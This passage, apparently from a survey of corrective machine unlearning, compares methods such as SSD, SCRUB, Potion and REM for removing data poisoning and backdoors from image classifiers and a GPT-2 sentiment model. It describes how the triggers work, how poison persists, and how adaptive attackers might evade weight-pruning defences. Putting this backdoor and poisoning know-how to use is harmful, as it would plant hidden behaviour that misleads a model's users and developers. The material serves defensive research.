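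SCRUB, from Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, also trains a copy of the damaged network. Where the bad-teacher method gives the copy random outputs to imitate, SCRUB drives it away from the original network's outputs on the identified subset. Writing $d(x)$ for the KL divergence between the original network's output and the copy's, and $\ell(x,y)$ for the ordinary training loss, it minimises

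$$\frac{a}{N_r}\sum_{x\in S_{tr}\setminus S_f} d(x)\;+\;\frac{b}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_{tr}\setminus S_f}\ell(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in S_f} d(x),$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain set and the identified subset, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that the user sets. The minus sign rewards distance from the original on the identified pictures. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss oscillated when they optimised all three terms together. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the identified subset and a pass over the retain set, and finishes with extra passes over the retain set to repair any damage. In the benchmark it runs for 1,000 steps, and the forgetting passes are confined to the first 200.

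Kurmanji and colleagues had already tested SCRUB on mislabelled images, but they gave the method every mislabelled image. The 2022 version of the confusion test also supplied the full set. None of the five methods was designed to work when only some of the corrupted data had been identified.

### What the methods achieved

The next table summarises the results. The accuracy columns give the change in retain accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, averaged over all values of α. Before unlearning, retain accuracy was 90.52% for the model with the backdoor and 92.36% for the model with swapped labels.

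| Method | Corrected accuracy, backdoor | Corrected accuracy, swapped labels | Retain accuracy, backdoor | Retain accuracy, swapped labels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | no gain below α = 0.8 | rises steadily with α | +0.75 | +0.44 | 49.93 |
| Fine-tuning | poor unless α is high | rises gradually | +0.97 | +0.79 | 10.52 |
| SSD | recovers from α = 0.1 | no gain at any α | −8.94 | −1.63 | 1.80 |
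| Bad teacher | poor | poor | +0.29 | +0.23 | 33.19 |
| SCRUB | better than fine-tuning, but needs high α | rises gradually, below fine-tuning | +0.69 | −3.27 | 16.86 |

SSD removed the backdoor with only 50 poisoned pictures identified, which retraining could not do even with 400. This was the most encouraging result in the benchmark, because it showed that a method can generalise from a small part of the poison to the rest. However, SSD also lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.94 points, from 90.52% to about 81.6%, so the repaired network makes nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the backdoored one. On CIFAR-100 the loss was smaller, at 3.25 points. A company whose classifier faces a real attacker might accept that loss of accuracy, but many would not.

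Goel and colleagues' claim that the methods other than SSD preserved retain accuracy holds for backdoors but not for swapped labels on CIFAR-10, where SCRUB lost 3.27 points, twice as much as SSD.

Removing poisoned data can hardly explain why retraining gained 0.75 points on clean pictures. The gain varied by only about 0.06 points across the values of α, so it was nearly the same whether retraining left out 50 poisoned pictures or all 500. Ordinary variation between training runs is one possible explanation for the small gains in the table, and the fine-tuned network also had 1,000 extra steps of training.

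SSD runs in 1.80 minutes, about 28 times faster than retraining. The bad-teacher method is the slowest after retraining, presumably because each step uses the outputs of teacher networks as well as the student's. Tuning adds to these times. If the figures are for single runs, trying all 50 combinations of SSD's settings one after another would take 90 minutes, longer than retraining. A developer could shorten this considerably by computing the importance values once and reusing them for every combination. SCRUB has no similar shortcut, and the eight settings that Goel and colleagues tried would take about 135 minutes.

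SSD removed the backdoor at every value of α and SCRUB removed it only at high α, but each needed particular settings to do so. SSD's failure on swapped labels depends less on tuning, because none of the 50 combinations of settings beat the unrepaired CIFAR-10 model at any α.

### Why retraining fails until nearly all the poison is gone

If the company finds and deletes 400 of its 500 tampered pictures before retraining, 100 remain, which is about 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues also ran the benchmark with only 0.2% of the training data poisoned from the start, which is also 100 pictures in CIFAR-10, and they report the same trends. The 100 pictures the company missed are therefore still enough to plant the backdoor.

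For a backdoor, then, the curve for retraining is really a dose-response curve of the attack, read from right to left. It stays flat as long as the remaining dose is sufficient and rises steeply once the dose becomes too small. Swapped labels behave differently, as some arithmetic for the main CIFAR-10 settings shows:

| α | Poisoned pictures left | Share of the retain set | Correct labels among remaining cats and dogs |
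|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 450 | 0.9% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.2% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The last column starts at 50% because half of the cats are labelled "dog" and half of the dogs are labelled "cat", so the labels initially contain no information about which animal is which. Each wrong label the developer removes raises the share of correct labels, so retraining improves at each step.

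The difference comes from the evidence that remains in the retain set. When a dog is labelled "cat", thousands of correctly labelled dogs contradict that label. But every training picture with the white patch has the label zero, so the network has no examples from which to learn that the patch is irrelevant. Training makes about 41 passes through the data, so the 100 leftover pictures reinforce the link between the patch and the label zero about 4,100 times in total.

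This also explains why methods that train on the retain set or protect the network's behavior on it fail. Fine-tuning and SCRUB keep training the network on patched pictures labeled zero, and the bad-teacher method preserves the network's original answers to them. Schoepf and colleagues point out more generally that a method that strictly protects performance on all retained data also protects the poison in it.

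The 80% threshold does not hold for every method or every kind of corruption. In the benchmark, SSD removed backdoors with an identified fraction of 0.1, and retraining had no such threshold when the corruption was swapped labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* nevertheless reports, as a general finding, that existing methods degrade rapidly when the identified fraction falls below 0.8. Even for retraining on backdoors, the threshold should depend on how much of the data was poisoned to begin with. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 1,000 pictures, the developer would have to find 90% to get down to the same 100. With 0.2% poisoned, finding 80% leaves only 20 pictures, which may be too few to plant the backdoor. The evidence at 0.2% is ambiguous, because Goel and colleagues call those results consistent with the others but name only the 1% and 2% settings when they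 state that retraining fails up to α = 0.8.

A different trigger would probably move the threshold too. As the developer removed samples, a faint pattern that a network needs many examples to learn would lose its effect sooner, while a very conspicuous one might still work with only a handful left. The benchmark uses a single trigger, so its results don't show how far the threshold would shift.

### Why SSD removes backdoors and leaves swapped labels in place

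SSD never trains on the retain set, so the leftover poison cannot retrain the backdoor into the network. But SSD does use the whole training set, including the 450 unidentified poisoned pictures, to calculate importance. Schoepf and colleagues explain that these pictures are such a small part of the average that they barely raise the general importance of the backdoor's weights, and so do little to protect those weights from shrinking.

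Suppose, as an idealised case, that one weight matters only for patched pictures, with an importance of 1 for each of them and 0 for every other picture. Its average importance is 1 over the company's 50 identified pictures and 500/50,000 = 0.01 over the 50,000 training pictures, so the ratio is 100. The ratio would be the same if the company had identified all 500 patched pictures, because neither average depends on the fraction identified. Real networks are messier, but the example shows why a method based on averages can work at α = 0.1, as long as the identified pictures are numerous and varied enough for a decent estimate.

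Shrinking these weights can also restore the right answer, whereas the bad-teacher method would at best produce a guess. A network with a backdoor still classifies pictures correctly when they lack the patch, so it still recognises the ordinary features of each class. The patch overrides those features by strongly raising the score for class zero. Once SSD weakens this effect, the ordinary features determine the answer again. Goel and colleagues give a similar explanation and note that earlier defences had removed backdoors by pruning a small number of weights.

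Goel and colleagues suggest that for swapped labels there is no small group of weights to find. In the first version of the benchmark, they hypothesized that confusion between two classes changes how the network represents ordinary cats and dogs, and that the effect is spread across many weights. To check this in the October version, they computed the importance ratio of every weight and plotted the distribution for each kind of corruption. A few weights had extreme ratios with the backdoor, up to about 800, while none reached 200 with swapped labels.

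They take this as confirmation of the hypothesis. The histogram fits it, but the two corruptions also differ in size. In the main CIFAR-10 settings, swapped labels affect ten times as many pictures as the backdoor. By the idealised calculation above, that difference alone would lower the ratio of a specialised weight from 100 to 10, no matter how few specialised weights there were. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where each corruption covers 1% of the data.

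Goel and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests another possible reason, which is that an unlearning method sometimes has to learn something new. When half the labels in two classes are wrong, a network trained on them does little better than chance at telling new examples of the two apart. After someone deletes the wrong half, a retrained network can learn the difference from the correct labels that remain. SSD can only shrink existing weights, so it can't teach the network a distinction it never learned properly. This explanation is also incomplete, because SSD brought no improvement even when only a quarter of the cats and dogs had swapped labels and most labels were right. The damage was also milder in that setting, which left less to repair. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the benchmark doesn't separate them.

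On CIFAR-100 with swapped labels, SSD lowered retain accuracy by 5.43 points and corrected nothing. This loss is also odd because some of the 50 combinations set the threshold as high as a million, which should leave the network and its accuracy almost unchanged. The selection rule probably explains the loss, since a setting that scrambled the predictions on the identified pictures could score better under it than one that did no harm.

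### Two classes make the problem easier

PCam was meant as a more realistic application, but it is mainly interesting because it has only two classes. A developer who knows that a picture's label is wrong therefore also knows the right one, whereas in CIFAR-10 there would still be nine candidates.

Goel and colleagues predicted that having only two classes would help SCRUB. SCRUB drives the network away from its original answers on the identified pictures, and when one of two answers is wrong, the only alternative is the right one. As predicted, SCRUB performed well on PCam even when α was low. SSD again worked at small α, while retraining, fine-tuning and the bad-teacher method did poorly until the developer had identified most of the poison.

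The result helps separate two explanations for SCRUB's weakness on CIFAR-10: relearning from leftover poison and missing information about the correct class. Schoepf and colleagues stress that SCRUB's passes over the contaminated retain set can bring the backdoor back. But SCRUB also made such passes on PCam, including the last 800 of its 1,000 steps, and the repair survived. Relearning is therefore not enough by itself to defeat the method. The missing class information seems to matter a good deal, at least with the low learning rate that Goel and colleagues had to use to keep SCRUB stable, which may also have slowed any return of the backdoor.

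PCam is one dataset with one trigger, so its results are weak evidence about medical imaging in general. They are still a reason to be cautious about any corrective method tested only on two-class tasks, such as spam filtering, since its success may come from having only one alternative answer.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simple. They left out more complex corruptions because existing methods, including retraining, had already failed on these two. They say future benchmarks could add other kinds, such as samples that an attacker generates from scratch.

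The benchmark tests only identified subsets that are uniform random samples of the corrupted set, which probably makes SSD in particular look better than it would with a biased sample. SSD shrinks weights with high importance ratios, which compare the identified pictures with the training data as a whole. If a detection tool had found only the patched pictures with dark backgrounds, SSD would shrink some weights that handle dark backgrounds as well as those behind the backdoor.

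The benchmark also leaves out false positives (clean pictures flagged as corrupted), which would probably hurt some methods more than others. If half of the flagged pictures in the idealised example were clean, the ratio of the backdoor weight would fall from 100 to about 50, and SSD might still find the weight. SCRUB would train the network away from correct answers on the clean half, which on a two-class task, where SCRUB did best, would mean training it towards wrong answers.

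The attacker in these tests doesn't adapt to the defense. An adaptive attacker might know which repair method the company uses and design the poison accordingly. SSD seems to depend on the backdoor sitting in a few weights, so the attacker could try a trigger whose effect is spread over many, as the effect of swapped labels appears to be. Goel and colleagues ask for tests against such attackers. Until someone runs them, SSD's success at α = 0.1 is evidence only about backdoors triggered by a fixed white patch.

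The developer in the benchmark learns about the corruption only from the samples she has identified. The benchmark excludes other evidence that a company might have, such as user complaints about wrong answers or the findings of staff who deliberately attack the model. If she recognised the white patch as a backdoor trigger, she could use defences built specifically for backdoors. Goel and colleagues exclude these too, because they want one procedure that works for unknown manipulations.

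Finally, every experiment uses supervised image classification, with networks that train in less than an hour. Goel and colleagues expect the problem to arise in language modelling too, where training mostly uses no human labels, but they did not test it. Kolipaka and colleagues studied graph neural networks, in which a corrupted entry can also spoil the predictions for its neighbours.

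## Varying the kind of corruption as well as the share identified

In Goel and colleagues' benchmark, SSD removed a backdoor when only a tenth of the poison was identified, but it could not repair swapped labels at any identified fraction. The share of corruption identified therefore explains only part of a method's success. In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues add regularity as a second dimension. They test methods on a grid of ten identified fractions, from 0.1 to 1.0, and three kinds of corruption: random label errors (low regularity), interclass confusion (medium) and the white-patch backdoor (high). In the main tests, each kind affects 1,000 training pictures.

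On CIFAR-10, this makes the interclass confusion much milder than in Goel and colleagues' main setting. A tenth of the 10,000 pictures in the two classes have wrong labels, instead of half, so the network can learn the difference between the classes and memorise the wrong labels as exceptions, much as it does with random errors. The middle row of the grid is probably closer to the bottom row than one would expect from the labels "low", "medium" and "high".

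### Measuring regularity

To make regularity precise, Schoepf and colleagues recommend the consistency score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a corrupted picture $x$ with its wrong label $y$, it is

$$C(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_n\,\mathbb{E}_{D\subset S_m,\,|D|=n}\Big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x;D)$ is the prediction of a network trained on $D$. In words, a researcher draws random subsets of many sizes from the corrupted set, trains a network on each one without the picture in question, and counts how often these networks give the picture its wrong label anyway. A high score means that the other corrupted samples teach the same error.

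A picture with a random wrong label should score about 10% in a ten-class task, because the other errors contain no information about its label. A patched picture should score close to 100%. With interclass confusion, the networks have to learn to tell two classes apart, with their labels swapped, from at most 999 pictures. They should be right more than half the time but make many mistakes, so the score should fall between the other two.

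The score measures how well the corrupted samples agree with each other, but doesn't account for the effect of the clean data. All the patched pictures are labelled zero, so a network trained only on them would assign any picture to class zero, with or without a patch. A thousand ordinary pictures wrongly labelled "airplane" would therefore score just as high, even though thousands of correctly labelled pictures in the full training set contradict them. Schoepf and colleagues use the score mainly to justify their ranking, which they say agrees with scores already published for CIFAR-10.

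### What the leftover samples teach

Triantafillou and colleagues use a related measure, cross-influence, which describes how one training sample affects predictions on another. The cross-influence of sample $i$ on sample $j$ is

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(S_{tr})}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(S_{tr} \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

Removing a single patched picture from the training data has little effect on the model's predictions, even for other patched pictures, because the model learns the same rule from hundreds of others. The effect appears only when the patched pictures are removed as a group, so a measure based on deleting one sample at a time fails to detect the main danger of a backdoor.

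Patched pictures left in the training data can together restore the whole backdoor, while random errors do little harm beyond the mislabelled pictures themselves. Schoepf and colleagues accordingly found that, across the grid, retraining failed more suddenly as the corruption became more regular.

### Potion, a better SSD for backdoors

Potion, an earlier method with the same first author, was designed for backdoors. Like SSD, it shrinks weights that matter much more for the identified samples than for the training set as a whole. Schoepf and colleagues changed how SSD measures importance and how it decides how many weights to shrink.

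SSD measures how a small change in a weight affects the probability of the training label. Potion measures how it affects the length of the network's output vector:

$$\Omega_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x;\theta)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

This needs no labels. An intermediate version, loss-free SSD, used the square of the output's length. The derivative of the squared length is twice the length times the derivative of the length, so pictures with large outputs counted for more and the importance values became more extreme. Many of them ended up near zero, which is a problem because the training-set importance is the denominator of SSD's ratio. If a noisy estimate puts that importance at 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the ratio rises tenfold and the method may shrink a weight that has nothing to do with the backdoor.

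To choose how many weights to shrink, Potion starts cautiously and becomes more aggressive. It sets

$$s=25\cdot\frac{|S_f|}{|S_{tr}|},\qquad p=100-\log(1+100\,s),$$

and shrinks the weights whose ratios lie above the $p$-th percentile. For the company with 50 identified pictures among 50,000, $s$ starts at 0.025, so the first attempt changes roughly the top 1% of weights. Each further attempt raises $s$ by 10%, until the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the identified pictures falls to a fifth of its original value. The attempts are cheap because Potion calculates the importances only once. On CIFAR-10, that calculation took more than four seconds and each attempt about 0.2 seconds.

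Across Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests, Potion lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD. Both the new search and the new importance measure contributed to the improvement. With the new search, accuracy fell by 3.76 points using SSD's importance measure, 2.62 using the loss-free measure and 1.41 using the unsquared version. The search also worked when only one picture had been identified. In that case, Potion brought corrected accuracy to 68% of what clean retraining achieves, while SSD left it at 18%, the same as with no repair.

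Potion hardly benefits from finding more of the poison. Its repair averaged 93.72% over all identified fractions and was 94.50% when every poisoned picture was identified. Clean retraining reached 99.99% in that case, so the gap of about 5.5 points comes from the weight-shrinking itself rather than from missed poison.

Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on a vision transformer, a larger and more modern kind of image network, which they fine-tuned on poisoned data. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The entries are corrected accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by clean retraining, averaged over all identified fractions.

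| Dataset and trigger | No repair | Retraining | Potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, white patch | 12.64 | 25.82 | 97.28 |
| Imagenette, sine wave over the picture | 14.25 | 26.15 | 80.78 |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 56.33 | 65.43 | 97.67 |
| ImageNet, white patch | 11.02 | 39.80 | 70.83 |
| ImageNet, sine wave over the picture | 43.93 | 65.11 | 68.00 |
| ImageNet, patch in a random corner | 53.81 | 70.60 | 96.87 |

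These are among the largest image models in the corrective unlearning literature, and the results are mixed. The faint sine wave was the hardest trigger to remove, and on ImageNet Potion beat retraining by only three points for that trigger. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that healing is harder with 1,000 classes because there are more wrong classes the model can predict. That can't be the whole explanation, since Potion almost completely healed the model of the random-corner patch, also with 1,000 classes. The network had learned that trigger less thoroughly, which may have helped.

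### Where Potion breaks

In *Potion*, Schoepf and colleagues deliberately left out label errors. They argued that the network must memorise each wrong label individually, so the mislabelled pictures have nothing in common that a method could unlearn. On the grid, Potion did well on backdoors but ruined the model on many other tasks.

Schoepf and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the corruption sits in a small number of weights. The stopping rule probably makes the damage worse. When the errors are scattered, shrinking the top 1% of weights barely changes how the model labels the identified pictures, so the search keeps moving to the next 1%. By the time the model has dropped enough of the wrong labels, it has also lost much of its ability to classify ordinary pictures.

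Potion can also fail on backdoors if enough of the data is poisoned. In Mozafari and colleagues' tests with CLIP on CIFAR-10, it removed the attack and left clean accuracy at 98.4% when 2% of the training images were poisoned, but it ruined the model at 10%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell more gradually, from 87.8% with 2% poisoned to 73.5% with 10% and 49.4% with 20%.

In the idealised calculation for SSD, a weight that matters only for patched pictures has an importance ratio of one divided by the poisoned share, which is 50 at 2%, 10 at 10% and 5 at 20%. The backdoor's weights therefore stand out less as the poisoned share grows, which may explain the collapse. Some of the collapse may also come from how the test adapted Potion. Mozafari and colleagues gave Potion newly patched pictures instead of identified training samples and ran it without the training set, which its own algorithm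 uses as a reference. Either way, the size of the corrupted set looks like a third dimension that the grid holds fixed.

### Example-Tied Dropout, a method for random errors

Example-Tied Dropout (ETD), which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2023, works best at the opposite end of the grid. It divides each layer's neurons into those that every picture uses and those reserved for memorisation. Before training, ETD randomly assigns each picture a fixed set of the reserved neurons, called its mask. During training, the picture passes through only the shared neurons and its own mask. After training, the developer switches off all the reserved neurons.

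If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck", the shared neurons are unlikely to learn that label, because it contradicts the other cat pictures. The picture's private neurons can learn it, and the error disappears when the developer switches them off. A backdoor survives this because hundreds of pictures pair a white patch with "class zero", and the shared neurons learn that pattern like any other.

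ETD uses no identified samples, so its result is the same at every identified fraction. It still scored 50.11% on the grid with ResNet-9, slightly more than retraining without the identified subset (48.52%). It lowered clean accuracy by about two points, which Schoepf and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between training with the reserved neurons and predicting without them. A classifier already trained in the ordinary way would have to be retrained from scratch to use ETD.

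A smaller network has a similar effect, because it has less capacity to memorise. When Schoepf and colleagues halved the size of ResNet-9, its score without unlearning rose from 13.78% to 31.72%, while clean accuracy fell by only about one point. Very small networks memorised almost no random errors but were also much worse classifiers. Neither a smaller network nor ETD weakened the backdoor.

### How REM works

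REM (Redirection for Erasing Memory) borrows the idea of disposable neurons and applies it after training. It starts from an ordinary trained network, called the base network, and has four steps.

In the Expand step, REM adds new neurons with random weights to each layer. In ResNet-9, these are extra channels in the convolutional layers. The new neurons hold the corruption until the last step.

**Remove.** REM then drives the base network away from the attacker's labels on the identified pictures. Plain gradient ascent would do this by increasing the loss without limit, which can wreck the model. REM uses Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues developed for language models in 2024. In Schoepf and colleagues' version for classifiers, let $r$ be the current loss on an identified picture divided by its loss before unlearning. With their setting of $\beta=1$, the expression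 to maximise simplifies to

$$2\log(1+r).$$

The slope of the NPO loss is $2/(1+r)$, so NPO is in effect gradient ascent that weakens as the loss grows. At the start $r=1$ and the slope is 1. If the original loss was 0.05 and has risen to about 2.3, the level of random guessing among ten classes, then $r=46$ and the slope is about 0.04. This step stops when the base network agrees with the wrong labels on fewer than 20% of the identified pictures. It never uses the retain set, so the unidentified poison can't interfere, but the step does damage ordinary accuracy.

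**Repair and redirect.** To undo that damage, REM trains the expanded network on the whole training set, including the corrupted pictures and their wrong labels. As in ETD, each picture passes through the whole base network and a mask of its own, which covers a fifth of the new neurons. All the identified pictures share one mask. Since all of them pull those neurons towards the corruption, the shared mask becomes a channel for it. Meanwhile, REM keeps applying NPO to the base network. The combined objective, again with $\beta=1$, is to maximise

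$$2\log(1+r_{base})-2\log(1+r_{all}),$$

averaged over the pictures, where $r_{base}$ is the loss ratio of the base network alone on the identified pictures and $r_{all}$ is that of the expanded network on the whole training set. The expanded network thus learns to fit everything, while the base network has to stay wrong about the attacker's labels. REM repeats the removal and repair steps for up to ten passes through the data, a quarter of the original training.

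**Discard.** Finally, REM deletes the new neurons and keeps the repaired base network.

An unidentified patched picture has a random mask, and on average a fifth of its active new neurons also belong to the shared channel. Because of this overlap, the network already has a way to fit the picture's wrong label without changing the base. Schoepf and colleagues also tested an ideal version in which every corrupted picture, identified or not, uses the shared mask. No developer could run this version, but it gives an upper limit on REM's performance, and the real REM came close to it.

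Schoepf and colleagues tracked the redirection during a backdoor test with half the poison identified. The base network's agreement with the attacker's labels on the corrupted pictures fell from 99% to about 10%, while the expanded network continued to fit them. They describe 10% as random chance. A perfect repair would also give about 10%, because about a tenth of the patched pictures really belong to class zero, so only the Healed score can distinguish the two.

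### Results on the grid

The table gives the average Utility × Healed over all 30 combinations for ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and the vision transformer trained on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Method | ResNet-9 | ResNet-9 trained with ETD | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 73.40 | 73.19 | 73.27 |
| NPO | 56.40 | 67.10 | 65.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.50 | 65.82 | 67.14 |
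| Retraining | 48.52 | – | 56.36 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.51 | 54.13 | 54.07 |
| SCRUB | 42.69 | 59.85 | 55.29 |
| Bad teacher | 41.60 | 58.32 | 52.40 |
| Potion | 36.16 | 51.30 | out of memory |
| No unlearning | 31.72 | 50.11 | 51.02 |

REM leads by 17 points on the ordinary ResNet-9, but only by about 6 on the transformer and on the ETD-trained network. Both of those networks had memorised fewer of the low-regularity errors, so REM had less to add. Gradient ascent is also much faster, taking 0.2% of the original training time, compared with 10.7% for REM, 14.0% for SCRUB and 24.7% for the bad teacher.

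In the paper's one direct test of REM on random label errors, with half of the errors identified, REM healed 75% to 77% of the corrupted pictures in three runs. Even if it fixed every identified picture, it must also have got at least about half of the unidentified ones right, though the network may never have memorised some of those.

### What the redirection contributes

Schoepf and colleagues ran REM with parts of the repair step missing, and the results complicate their account of why it works.

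| Version (ResNet-9, ordinary training) | Utility × Healed |
|---|---|
| NPO alone | 56.40 |
| NPO, then fine-tuning on the retain set with NPO still active | 69.82 |
| Redirection, without NPO during the repair | 71.38 |
| Full REM | 73.40 |

Without redirection, REM needs no new neurons and scores 13.4 points higher than NPO. Redirection, which the REM paper calls essential, adds another 3.6 points, bringing the lead to 17.0. The standard errors of the two REM scores are 1.85 and 1.43 points, so the averages alone don't firmly establish the 3.6-point difference, although a task-by-task comparison might.

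The strong result without redirection is surprising, because fine-tuning on a contaminated retain set is expected to restore backdoors. Continuing to apply NPO probably prevents this, because the network can't easily relearn "patch means class zero" from the unidentified pictures while NPO penalises the same answer on the identified ones. If that is right, much of REM's advantage comes from applying NPO throughout the repair, and a simpler method might get most of the benefit.

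### Is REM universal?

The paper's title describes REM as a step "towards a universal unlearning method", but its discussion calls REM the first universal method for the grid. The headline score of 73.40% comes from a ResNet-9 at half its usual size, which memorises less. On the full-size network, REM scored 59.65%, still ahead of NPO (47.20%), gradient ascent (44.20%) and retraining (40.41%). However, it healed only 65% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 81% on the smaller network. The lower score is more relevant to a company that already has a full-size model in service.

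REM also came first on Imagenette with 100 corrupted pictures, scoring 60.98%. SCRUB scored 54.52%, retraining 51.49% and gradient ascent 38.05%. Schoepf and colleagues explain that when only 100 pictures are corrupted, the unidentified ones do less to bring the corruption back, so methods that train on the retain set perform better.

The ranking of the methods below REM is unstable in other ways. In a further test, Schoepf and colleagues reduced the masks from 20% to 5% of the disposable neurons and concluded that the results "do not vary greatly". This is true of REM, which scored 76.38% on ResNet-9 and 69.33% on the transformer. But Potion rose to second place on ResNet-9 with 67.68%, and NPO fell to 50.37% on the transformer, slightly below the score without unlearning. The grid is good evidence that REM beats these rivals, but weaker evidence about which of them a developer should try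 next.

The range of corruptions is also narrow for a universal method. The high-regularity row has only a fixed patch, and nothing like the faint sine wave that Potion handled worst. REM needs the whole training set, and every identified picture has to be corrupted. A clean picture flagged by mistake would share the channel with the corrupted ones, while NPO pushed the base network away from the picture's correct label. Schoepf and colleagues argue that the design should carry over to language models because its extra neurons fit into any transformer, but they tested only image classifiers.

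Later work has adopted the idea of regularity without testing REM independently. Mozafari and colleagues compared their backdoor results with Potion's. Triantafillou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on REM, offer a conceptual argument without new experiments, asking when a developer should spend more effort on finding corrupted samples and when she should rely on the method to generalise. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* states that correction gets harder as the identified fraction falls, but on the grid this depends on the method and the corruption. For a white-patch backdoor in a small network, Potion's result when every corrupted sample is identified is less than a point above its average. With random label errors and retraining, the developer corrects one more error with each additional mislabelled picture she finds.

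## Tests in which every poisoned sample is handed over

When a developer has found every corrupted sample, retraining without them gives a clean model, and an unlearning method only has to come close to that model with less computation. SSD removed a white-patch backdoor with only a tenth of the poison identified. But in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods with all of the poison identified, and none could undo every kind of attack.

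Yoon and colleagues consider poisoning a particularly informative test of unlearning, because the harm doesn't resemble the samples that cause it. A model can stop reproducing the poisoned samples and still behave the way the attacker wanted.

### Eight methods and a tenth of the computation

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran their experiments on two models. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). They also fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, for ten epochs to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. Each unlearning method could use at most 10% of the original training computation, or ten epochs for the images and one for the reviews. The poison made up 1.5%, 2% or 2.5% of CIFAR-10, which is 750 to 1,250 pictures.

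SSD and SCRUB are among the eight methods. The simplest of the others continues to train the model on the clean data, and noisy gradient descent does the same but adds a little random noise to each update. Two methods change only the last three layers. CFk continues to train them on the clean data, while EUk retrains them from scratch. The last two methods are gradient ascent on the poisoned samples and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the clean samples.

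In these tests, the developer has a complete and correct list of the poisoned samples. In practice, people can abuse unlearning requests, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearn and Burn* when they considered requests to remove data that was never in the training set.

### Four poisons with different effects

Indiscriminate poison lowers the model's accuracy on everything, so ordinary test accuracy measures both the damage and the repair. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the poisoned images could differ from the originals, and they concede that such an attack may be unrealistic. Generating the poison took them about a week.

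Targeted poison makes the model misclassify one picture that the attacker has chosen, without changing the rest of its behaviour. The changes to the training pictures are small and the labels remain correct, so a person checking the data would probably see nothing wrong. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the attack on 100 randomly chosen pictures and it failed on about 70, leaving about 30 that can be used to test whether unlearning worked.

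The language model test used a backdoor. After training on poisoned reviews, the model gives the attacker's chosen verdict on any review that contains the word "Disney". That word appears in 355 training reviews and 58 test reviews, so this result also depends on few cases.

Gaussian poison is random noise that does almost no harm. Researchers use it to test whether a model still carries traces of particular training samples, a question they usually try to answer with membership inference.

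### What membership inference can miss

The simplest version of membership inference looks at the loss $\ell$, which is high when the model gives the sample's label a low probability. Models usually have a lower loss on samples they trained on, so the tester chooses a threshold $\tau$ and classifies a sample $z$ as a training sample if

$$\ell(\theta,z)\le\tau,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate is the share of removed samples that the tester classifies as training samples, and the false positive rate is the share of never-seen samples that she classifies the same way. After perfect unlearning the two rates are equal at every threshold, because the removed samples are now like any others. Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

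A sample's loss also depends on how difficult the sample is. A clear photograph of a truck has a low loss whether or not the network was trained on it. When Pawelczyk and colleagues applied the loss test to ResNet-18, it did no better than chance at low false positive rates even before any unlearning, so a method that did nothing would have passed. Better versions of the test require training hundreds of "shadow" models to estimate what each sample's loss would be if the model had not been trained on it.

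*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a platform for comparing 23 unlearning methods, shows how much the choice of test matters. Its experiments use five versions of membership inference, each based on a different feature of the model's output. The scores below come from removing 1,000 pictures of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, and each score is the share of those pictures that the test classifies as never seen.

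| Model | Correctness | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy | All probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Retrained | 6.6% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Bad teacher | 0.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| SSD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 89.0% |

In the last two columns, the untouched model gets a perfect score, so Li and colleagues call those versions unreliable here. They treat a higher score as better in the other three, which is also doubtful, because the retrained model scores only 7% to 19%. SSD scored 100% for correctness because its network got every removed picture wrong, whereas the retrained network, which had never seen those pictures, got 93.4% of them right.

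### The Gaussian-noise test

Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid the problem of difficulty by marking the samples before training. They add a different pattern of random noise, $\xi_z$, to each chosen picture and record the patterns. Each number in a pattern comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2$. The noise contains no consistent signal for the model to learn, so it hardly affects accuracy, but training on the noisy pictures leaves a faint trace of their patterns in the weights.

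To look for the trace, the tester gives the model the clean version of the picture, $x$, with its label $y$. She calculates the input gradient, which gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would change if that number increased slightly. She then compares the gradient with the stored noise:

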